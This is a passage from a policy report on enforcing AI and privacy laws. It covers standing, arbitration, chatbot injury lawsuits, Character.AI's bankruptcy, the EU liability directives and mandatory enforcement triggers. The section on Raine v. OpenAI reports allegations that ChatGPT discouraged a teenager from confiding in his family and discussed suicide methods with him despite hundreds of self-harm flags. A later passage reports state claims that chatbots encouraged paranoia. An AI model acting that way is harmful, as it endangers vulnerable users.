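Private lawyers are a poor substitute for an official when the defendant has no money, the victims are few or the breach is hidden. They also have no duty to explain why they passed over a case. A state that allows both kinds of enforcement can cover more of these gaps than one that allows only one.

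### Standing, arbitration and class actions

Even when a statute gives people a right to sue, they can do so in federal court only if they have standing, which requires a concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could sue over the false label, because an error that stays in a company's files has not yet hurt anyone's reputation.

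Federal judges have generally accepted, as in *Cothron*, that taking a fingerprint without consent is a concrete harm. They have been less willing to treat a failure to publish a policy on deleting the data as one. A suit over a missing AI safety framework would probably face the same difficulty, because the claimant could not easily show how the omission harmed them.

Illinois state courts do not apply the federal rule, and they hear cases like Rosenbach's. Bloomberg Government's *Employees Fought for Biometric Privacy From AI in 2023* (2024) counted 81 federal lawsuits under the act in 2023, while Duane Morris found 417 class actions in all courts. Limiting damages to one recovery may push more cases into state courts, because federal courts often require a minimum amount in dispute. The law firm Jackson Lewis expects judges to reconsider whether some pending cases belong in federal court.

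Arbitration clauses are a more serious obstacle. Many terms of service and employment contracts require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, and few people will spend months pursuing $1,000 alone. Federal law makes these clauses enforceable, and states cannot exempt their privacy or AI laws from them.

Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which thousands of people file individual claims at once and the company owes a fee for each. More than 35,000 Samsung users filed such claims over face recognition in the phone's photo gallery. Samsung refused to pay about $4 million in initial fees. In 2024 a federal appeals court declined to force it into arbitration because the users had not proved that each of them was bound by Samsung's arbitration agreement.

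People who never accepted the terms, such as those whose photographs Clearview copied, can usually still sue. An attorney general usually can too, because he or she is not a party to the contract. This ability to sue is one of the best arguments for keeping a public enforcer alongside private suits.

In a class action, a judge must also find that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. Statutory damages make this easier to show because the court does not have to calculate each person's loss. A class of up to 6.5 million people accuses Apple of creating faceprints from their photographs without consent. At $5,000 per person, the claim could reach $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). Apple argued that the claims depend on how each user labelled their albums, but a judge certified the class in June 2026, and an appeals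 court declined to hear Apple's appeal.

The following month, the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a proposed class action against Samsung because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). The people suing Apple, by contrast, say it stored faceprints on its own servers. Companies can therefore avoid some liability by keeping the data on the user's phone, which is also better for privacy.

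### Who may sue under AI laws

Few AI laws give an individual the rights that the Illinois biometric act does.

| Law | Subject | Who may sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | People injured by the breach |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | State officials |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Discrimination in important decisions | Attorney general |
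| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AI built to discriminate or encourage self-harm, among other uses | Attorney general |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring software | The city |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Discrimination by AI at work | Workers, after complaining to a state agency |
| EU AI Act | AI models and systems | Public authorities, and consumer associations in collective actions |

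SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to chatbots designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. A person injured by a breach can seek the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

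The California right to sue is narrower than the Illinois one because the claimant must have suffered an "injury in fact", whereas Rosenbach had to show only the breach. A parent whose child harmed himself after a chatbot ignored his distress could sue under SB 243, and perhaps for negligence as well, but a user who was not given a required reminder and came to no harm probably could not.

SB 243 also repeats the drafting mistake that led to *Cothron*, because it sets a sum per violation without explaining how to count violations. If an operator withholds the required reminder from an injured child on 250 days, a court could count one violation and award $1,000, or count 250 and award $250,000. California could prevent years of litigation by clarifying this now.

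Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. Only the attorney general could enforce the original act, and the same appears to be true of the replacement. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for instance, tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states in the same document that the document creates no enforceable right.

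### Why legislators leave the right out

Illinois legislators included a right to sue in the state's 2008 biometric privacy law with little opposition, before anyone knew what it would cost. Businesses elsewhere have since cited Illinois as a warning. In April 2024, an association of life insurers gave a report by the Institute for Legal Reform to Vermont legislators, who were considering a privacy bill with a limited right to sue. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June, partly because he thought the right to sue would make Vermont unusually hostile to businesses, and the state Senate did not override the veto.

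SB 243 included a right to sue because its supporters could point to families whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, presented that right as a way for such families to hold companies accountable. Legislators find it harder to refuse a remedy to a bereaved parent than to an employee who never signed a biometric consent form.

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues against special liability for AI in general. Lyons thinks such liability discourages useful products and favours large companies that can afford lawyers and audits, and would rather apply existing law on fraud, discrimination and negligence to people and machines alike. The suits over fingerprint clocks showed that the worry about small companies is fair. But Lyons's main examples, Colorado's original act and New York City's hiring law, don't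 let private people sue over breaches of their special duties, so they are better evidence about the cost of compliance than about private litigation.

For frontier models, a more practical reason to leave enforcement to officials is that a skipped safety test often has no particular victim, so it is hard to say who should receive the $1,000. Legislators could let employees sue, or organisations like the German environmental group that challenged Volkswagen's software update.

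## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

Ordinary liability law already lets people sue a company whose carelessness or defective product hurt them, so people with serious injuries often don't need a special right to sue like the one Illinois legislators had to write into the state's biometric law. The parents of two teenagers who died sued Character.AI and OpenAI under ordinary liability law before any state had sued either company, and their cases probably pushed officials to act. But such suits need a visible victim and a defendant that can pay, and Character.AI, which is selling its business in bankruptcy, may not be able to pay much. The EU is about to make these claims easier to prove, though its new rules leave out many harms that AI can cause.

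### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, that this caused the injury, and that they suffered damage the law recognises. In a product liability case, most US states require the claimant to prove instead that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was. A design can be defective because a safer one was feasible, or because the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Missing warnings can also make a product defective.

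Causation is often the hardest part of a chatbot case. The claimant has to show that the injury would probably not have happened with a safer chatbot, but a model can answer the same message differently each time, so replaying the conversation can't settle the question. People who turn to a chatbot in despair may also have been ill already. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though many make exceptions where the defendant could foresee it. A jury may also divide the blame, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and a careless driver. Dividing the blame is harder when the user is a child, because the law expects less care from children.

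A family may have the chats, but the company holds much of the other evidence, including safety tests, warnings from staff and records of how it weighed safety against keeping users engaged. Claimants can demand these in discovery, when each side hands over documents, but they usually get little until a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability covers a physical book but not the ideas in it. Bad advice from a chatbot seems similar to bad advice in a book, but a missing age check is more like a missing guard on a machine.

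### Garcia and Raine

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026)). She said he had become deeply attached to a bot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and had since rehired them.

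In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She accepted that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. The claims against Google also survived, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the app.

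The ruling gave other families a way around the mushroom case, but other courts do not have to follow a trial judge, and Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations would support a claim if they were true. The case never reached a jury or an appeals court, because Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The company's later bankruptcy suggests that the families were wise to settle, but other claimants still don't know how far product liability law applies to chatbots.

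In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and had discussed suicide methods with him. The conversations continued, they alleged, even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. This last allegation may be the strongest part of their case because, if proven, it would show that the company could have foreseen the danger.

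OpenAI replied that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its safeguards. The first two points bear on causation, and a jury would have to take them seriously. The third is weaker, since a company that offers a product to teenagers should expect some of them to break the rules.

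### Whether the states followed the families

| Date | Families | Public officials |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas opens an investigation the same week |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | | California and Delaware write to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies |
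| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle five cases | Kentucky sues Character.AI |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI |
| By mid-November 2026 | | At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to users |

The order of events suggests that the private cases helped prompt the public ones. Days after the Raines sued, the attorneys general of California and Delaware mentioned the death of a young Californian in their letter to OpenAI. But officials were also reacting to the news. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about child safety. Their main example was a press report that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots flirt with children, though they also cited earlier lawsuits.

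The lawsuits' influence on the states' cases is hard to separate from that of publicity, because the lawsuits generated much of the publicity. Journalists can report on a complaint that quotes a child's last conversations, and officials can check its allegations. The suits probably sped up the states' cases, but good reporting might have been enough to start them.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Altman personally of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers even though it had encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. It also says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13. The state's task is easier than a bereaved family's in one respect, because to prove deception it has to show that OpenAI's safety claims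 were likely to mislead consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The states that had sued by November also alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, according to Boone. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases are separate from California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face.

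Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked an appeals court in July to throw out or reduce the Benavides verdict against Tesla. Both cases involve a company that allegedly oversold the safety of its product. His positions are compatible, since he objected mainly to the size of the punitive damages in the Tesla case, and they aren't evidence that he was favouring Tesla. But they give injured families a reason not to want to depend on him, and the Benavides family could take Tesla to trial without his support.

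### The harms that these suits reach and miss

Liability suits work best for plaintiffs like Garcia or the Raines, in whose cases the victim was identifiable, the injury was grave, the phone or computer held a record of the conversations, and a lawyer was willing to sue. A few firms now specialise in such cases. One of them, the Social Media Victims Law Center, acts for several families in the Character.AI litigation.

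If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action could combine the claims, unless the terms of service require individual arbitration. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

Hidden discrimination also tends not to lead to such suits. As in New York City, rejected job applicants rarely know that software was involved, and even those who suspect bias might need the software's scores for thousands of other applicants to prove it.

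Liability law covers almost no near misses, because a claimant must show damage. If a chatbot urges a child to self-harm and the child tells a teacher instead, the parents probably have no claim worth bringing, even though the next child may be harmed. A regulator can act on a near miss if somebody reports it.

Liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible harm far exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000 a year. A safeguard that removes the risk for $1 million a year would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Compulsory insurance could narrow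 this gap, but insurers would struggle to price an accident that has never happened.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can run out of money to pay its victims even if it hasn't caused a catastrophe. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which let it keep the app running while it looked for a buyer. CNN reported that the company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

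Character.AI listed potential liability from lawsuits among the causes of its bankruptcy filing, but it would probably have been in trouble without any lawsuits. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's report on a declaration by the chief executive. Computing alone cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, and total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

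A company's bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against it. People with injury claims generally become unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the professionals who run the bankruptcy. Public officials enforcing safety or consumer laws can usually continue their cases and can still get a court to order the company to change its conduct, but they too must collect any money through the bankruptcy.

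The buyer will not normally inherit the claims either. The company said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of them. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the opening bidder's contract required a court to find that the bidder was not liable for users' earlier conversations. The usual justification is that nobody would pay much for a business with an unknown number of lawsuits attached, so selling it without them raises more money for every creditor, including the injured. This is reasonable if the price is high enough to pay the injured.

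The prices in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale are low. The winning bidder for the app is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up one day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). A judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the company (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million, including "other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International put the cash part at $24.7 million in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology.

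The proceeds total about $45 million if Disney's payment is all in cash. The Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation for a single crash, before punitive damages. One award of that size would use up nearly all the proceeds, and Character.AI already owes others more than $50 million. At August's rate, it would also lose at least another $20 million before the planned closing. Insurance may cover some claims, but a family that sues now would be unwise to count on collecting much from Character.AI itself.

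Claimants may benefit from suing a richer defendant. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death and two months before his mother sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Much of that money went to Character.AI's investors. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case therefore helped Garcia, but claimants must prove Google's own part in the harm.

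As of 5 December 2026, the bankruptcy court had not approved the sales but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December. A second bidder is standing by in case Smirks and Pangs drops out. The company has said it will close the platform if no suitable buyer completes a purchase (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not specify how the bankruptcy would treat the remaining lawsuits.

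The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets, mainly over privacy rather than compensation. Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states had reserved their right to object two days after the bankruptcy filing (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations from the sale. After the auction, Character.AI said accounts of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

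That looks like a concession to the states, and individual families would have struggled to win it. But Character.AI did not say in its announcement what would happen to the excluded chats. They may be the best evidence that other injured children have, so deleting them would protect the children's privacy but weaken their claims.

### Two European directives

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was one of two ways the EU has considered to help people sue over AI. It was meant to help claimants who had to prove fault, as in a negligence case. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant proved fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault had influenced what the AI did.

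In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry and several governments had long opposed it, although the timing looked suspicious because US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI rules in Paris that same week.

The new Product Liability Directive survived. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles the question that Conway could answer only for one case. Free open-source software that is not part of a commercial activity is exempt. Chatbots already on the market may stay under the 1985 rules, which leave the status of software unclear, but this gap should shrink quickly because companies replace their models so often.

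The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

| Problem for the claimant | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The company holds the evidence | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible, while protecting trade secrets |
| The company refuses to disclose it | The court presumes that the product is defective |
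| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage | The court presumes that the product is defective |
| The defect is proven and the damage is typical of it | The court presumes that the defect caused the damage |
| The technology makes proof excessively difficult | The court presumes a defect, causation or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like the Raines', it could show that the chatbot had repeatedly urged the user to get help, and the court would have to decide whether that was enough. American discovery is generally broader than disclosure in Europe, so the new rules partly close the gap between European and American claimants. The presumptions about complex technology go further than most American law.

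The presumption about safety rules is the most relevant to selective enforcement. A claimant who can prove that a chatbot broke a relevant safety duty in the AI Act could use the breach in court even if the AI Office had decided not to fine the company. Because the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, the presumption will help fewer people until December 2027.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. A rejected job applicant would have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, and now depends on national law and the EU's rules on discrimination and data protection.

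The directive also does not require AI companies to carry insurance. If a developer outside the EU cannot pay, an injured person may be able to sue its European importer or representative instead. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may set up a compensation fund but are not required to.

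## Rules that force a regulator to act: banks and water pollution

When a breach has not yet injured anyone who could sue, legislators who do not trust the regulator to act can require it to do so through a mandatory enforcement trigger. The United States has had one for weak banks since 1991, and California has had one for water polluters since 2000. Both got officials to take steps they had often put off, but the best studies find no clear effect on the cost of bank failures or on most kinds of pollution. The banking rule relies on a measure that responds too late, and the water rule came with a small penalty and no extra staff. For AI, a duty to either act or publish reasons for not acting looks more workable than a duty to penalise.

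### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and repaid its depositors and other lenders. Losses come out of capital first. Once capital is nearly gone, the owners have little more to lose and may gamble with deposits that the government insures. Closing a failing bank early therefore tends to save the insurer money, but regulators often prefer forbearance, letting the bank carry on in the hope that it recovers.

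Regulators often practiced forbearance during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed, and politicians sometimes encouraged them to. In 1987 five senators met the regulators examining Lincoln Savings. Its owner, Charles Keating, had given or raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. The senators said they were only helping a constituent. The examiners soon recommended a government takeover, but Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

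Most forbearance probably had more ordinary causes. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases of troubled banks and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. GAO blamed regulators' wide discretion combined with their preference for cooperating with banks. In its testimony *Bank Supervision*, it proposed "tripwires" that would require regulators to act forcefully against specific unsafe practices.

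Congress passed a law that year requiring "prompt corrective action", but tied the compulsory steps mainly to a bank's capital. The table shows the thresholds in force when GAO reviewed the system in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised the minimums for Tier 1 capital, the most reliable kind, which is mostly shareholders' money. When assets are risk-weighted, a risky loan counts more than a safe bond of the same size.

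| Category | Total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital ÷ total assets | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Restrict deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Require a plan to restore capital, and limit growth |
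| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Also take a stronger step, such as replacing managers or making the bank sell shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank's worst ratio determines its category. In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank has ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5%. The first two are adequate, but the third makes the bank undercapitalised.

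The 90-day deadline has an exception. The regulator may choose another course if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees and the regulator documents why that course would better serve the law's purpose. Even the strictest step in the law therefore requires the regulator either to act or to explain why it chose another course.

### Bank failures after 2008

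Before the financial crisis, regulators generally applied the rule as written to the banks that GAO reviewed in 2007. That was an easy test because hardly any banks were failing. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds. Of those, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money.

GAO compared these 270 banks with 25 others that failed without triggering the rule. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses one to three percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

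The comparison is weak because the group of 25 banks was small, its banks tended to be larger, and the same law applied to every bank in the study. FDIC officials believe that healthy banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and a comparison of failed banks would miss that benefit. But the rule's purpose under the U.S. Code is to resolve banks' problems at "the least possible long-term loss" to the fund, and GAO found no convincing sign that the rule had reduced losses.

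The main problem was that the rule took effect too late, because a bank's capital falls only after the bank admits that its loans have gone bad. At the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1% at healthy ones, yet most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after spending two quarters or less below the thresholds. Banks also estimate their own loan losses, so they have some control over when the rule applies to them. People GAO interviewed for a later review thought the crisis could have been milder if banks had recognized those losses earlier.

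Regulators usually knew that a bank was in trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or waited until just before the bank failed or crossed a threshold. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, some observers wanted to give regulators more discretion, while others thought regulators had been too reluctant to use the rule. The watch-list record supports the second group, because regulators already had discretion to act while banks were on the list and often did little with it.

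The evidence on favouritism is mostly opinion. Regulators told GAO that the rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them, the kind of pressure the senators in the Keating case were accused of applying. But some officials and an industry group said that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. The rule may help regulators resist a banker's allies more than it helps them overcome the fear of closing a very large bank.

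### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without the capital rule forcing anyone to act. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave most of these losses out of its capital as long as it planned to hold the bonds until they matured. By the end of 2022 the losses on those bonds came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity, but its reported capital was well above the thresholds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and California closed the bank the next day. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion.

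Supervisors had seen many of SVB's weaknesses before it failed. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group (*Bank Supervision*, 2024). Supervisors began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded, with hindsight, that supervisors should have downgraded the bank earlier. It also found that the hours supervisors spent on SVB fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets grew from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion.

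GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. Federal Reserve officials said of their own procedures that specific criteria could leave examiners too little room to deal with new risks. A limit on unrecorded bond losses would have caught SVB, but the next bank may fail for a different reason. A trigger based on poor management would cover more cases, but examiners would have to decide whether management was poor, which brings back the discretion the trigger was meant to remove.

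Congress had already ordered something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early action against large bank holding companies, using other measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finalised it, which shows that a mandatory trigger does little if officials can ignore the duty to create it.

The FDIC tried a milder remedy in August 2023, when it told examiners to consider enforcement action whenever a serious concern was repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who thought enforcement unnecessary had to justify that to managers in writing. The public does not see these explanations, but an auditor could compare them.

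### California's minimum penalty for water pollution

California adopted its minimum penalty because officials' workloads and priorities had "inevitably" led to uneven penalties, according to the California Water Boards' *Water Code Violators Held Accountable Under Mandatory Minimum Penalty Law*. Since January 2000, the state's water boards have had to charge at least $3,000 for each of these violations:

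- A discharge that exceeds the permit limit by 40% or more for a Group I pollutant, such as suspended solids or ammonia, or by 20% or more for a Group II pollutant, such as copper or cyanide.
- The fourth and each later breach of a limit within six months, however small.
- Each full 30 days that a monitoring report is late (since 2004).

Suppose a sewage plant's permit allows 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, and the plant reports 45. The excess is (45 − 30) ÷ 30, or 50%, so the board must charge $3,000. A reading of 40 would be 33% over the limit and would not require a charge unless the plant had already broken its limits three times in the previous six months. If the pollutant were copper, a 33% excess would require the charge even without earlier violations.

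A reading of 300 would be 900% over the limit, but the minimum penalty would still be $3,000. The boards may charge more, but when they reviewed the violations they had not penalised in 2008, they judged that fewer than 1% of the facilities deserved a higher penalty. Late reports can cost far more than pollution, since a plant that never files one required report owes $36,000 after a year. Some companies faced such penalties for failing to report that they had discharged nothing, and in 2009 the boards' enforcement office recommended exempting them from the mandatory penalty.

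### How the water boards carried out their duty

For years the boards often failed to impose the penalties. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Report of the Statewide Initiative On Mandatory Minimum Penalty Enforcement* (2009) counted 12,348 violations at 464 facilities from 2000 to 2007 that nobody had acted on. The boards had never received extra staff for the work. They had also granted at least 311 exemptions that appeared to have no basis in the law. For example, some officials had cancelled the penalty for a late report once the report arrived.

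The law had not ended the uneven enforcement that prompted it. The backlog ranged from 18% of violations in one region to more than 90% in another, so a polluter's chance of escaping a mandatory penalty still depended heavily on its location.

In 2008 the boards pushed to clear the backlog, mostly by sending polluters letters that offered to settle for the minimum penalty. By March 2009 they had taken a first step on 99% of the old violations. But the duty to punish every defined breach had pulled staff away from the worst polluters. The entire enforcement unit in Los Angeles worked only on the backlog for months. It postponed inspections and responses to complaints, and decided to seek the minimum penalty in at least four cases where it had considered larger ones.

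Early on, supporters of the law credited it with a large fall in pollution. The Los Angeles Times' *Water Pollution Crackdown Pays Off* reported that average monthly violations fell from 1,800 in 1999 to 874 in 2002. Those figures have no comparison group, and the boards were neglecting thousands of violations at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the penalty caused.

*Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It compares California's public sewage plants with those in 33 other states, weighted to resemble California before the 2008 enforcement push. More enforcement had no detectable effect on ammonia, solids or oxygen-consuming waste. Bacteria and other pathogens may have declined, but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Late reports from private companies dropped sharply after 2008,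 although the study had no data from other states to compare them with.

The study tests a jump in enforcement rather than the law itself, and it relies on the plants' own readings. Such self-reported data is sometimes falsified. Between 2004 and 2007, for example, a drinks manufacturer falsified its reports to hide pollution it was sending to a public sewage plant. Still, the pattern makes sense. Filing a report on time costs almost nothing, whereas one operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000". One city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines. The minimum fine has stayed at $3,000 since 2000, despite 81% inflation.

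The penalties had more effect when they accumulated. Pismo Beach, a small coastal city, received about $375,000 in penalties over five years and then completed a $14 million overhaul of its plant. Another plant's operator asked to be fined, hoping the fine would persuade the city council to pay for improvements.

Officials can also lawfully relax the duty. A board may give a plant an extended schedule for meeting its limits and waive the penalties in the meantime. Treves and colleagues estimate that such schedules saved the utility in Soda Springs, a ski town with 81 permanent residents, at least $960,000. The utility eventually upgraded its plant and complied, so the leniency may have been wise. The economists Kang and Silveira found that California's regulators penalised similar violations differently. These differences may reflect local knowledge as well as favouritism. According to Treves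 and colleagues, Kang and Silveira's model suggests that discretion produces better results overall than a uniform rule.

Since 2010 the boards have had to act on each violation within 18 months. The State Water Resources Control Board's *2024 Water Code Section 13385(o) Enforcement Report* counted 1,428 violations from 2024 that carried the minimum penalty. By 15 December 2025 the boards had taken some action on 47% of them and fully resolved 22%. But only about 46% of the violations had passed the 18-month deadline by then, assuming they were spread evenly over 2024. The yearly number of violations has fallen by about 37% since 2010, though again there is no comparison group to show whether the rule caused the fall.

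The boards do much better when the required step takes little work. Their stormwater programme, which has a legal duty to send notices to companies that miss reports, responded to 96% of violations in 2024. But most of its responses were notices, and only 84 of 2,855 actions in the latest financial year were penalties. If an industrial site fails to register for a stormwater permit, section 13399.33 of the California Water Code requires the board to charge it at least $5,000 a year, unless the board makes "express findings" that explain why not.

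### When a court will order an agency to act

An American court can order an agency to perform a neglected duty only if the duty is specific. In the leading case, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the federal Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law said the government "shall" manage such land so as not to impair its suitability for protection.

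The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the groups. Justice Scalia wrote that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. Congress had required the bureau to achieve a result but had left it free to choose how, and Scalia did not want judges supervising the daily management of public land.

A deadline makes a duty easier to enforce. If a law requires an agency to issue rules within six months, a court can order the agency to issue them but cannot dictate their content. The EU's new deadlines for data protection cases likewise leave the content of the draft decision open. Under the standard in *Norton*, a requirement to impose a $3,000 penalty is specific enough for a court to enforce. An American judge would find it much harder to apply the AI Act's duty to take "appropriate measures" after an accident.

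Somebody must also be entitled to sue. In *United States v. Texas*, a 2023 immigration case, the states could not enforce the word "shall" because they lacked standing. The same problem could arise with the rule on early action that the Federal Reserve has not issued. Issuing a rule is a discrete step, but it is unclear who, before a bank failed, could show that the lack of a rule had injured them. A state can largely avoid this problem by naming in the statute who may sue and sending the cases to its own courts.

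### A trigger for AI incidents

Some states already require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and those reports could supply the trigger. An illustrative rule might read as follows:

1. When a developer reports an incident, or the enforcer learns of one from somebody else, the enforcer opens a numbered file within 10 working days.
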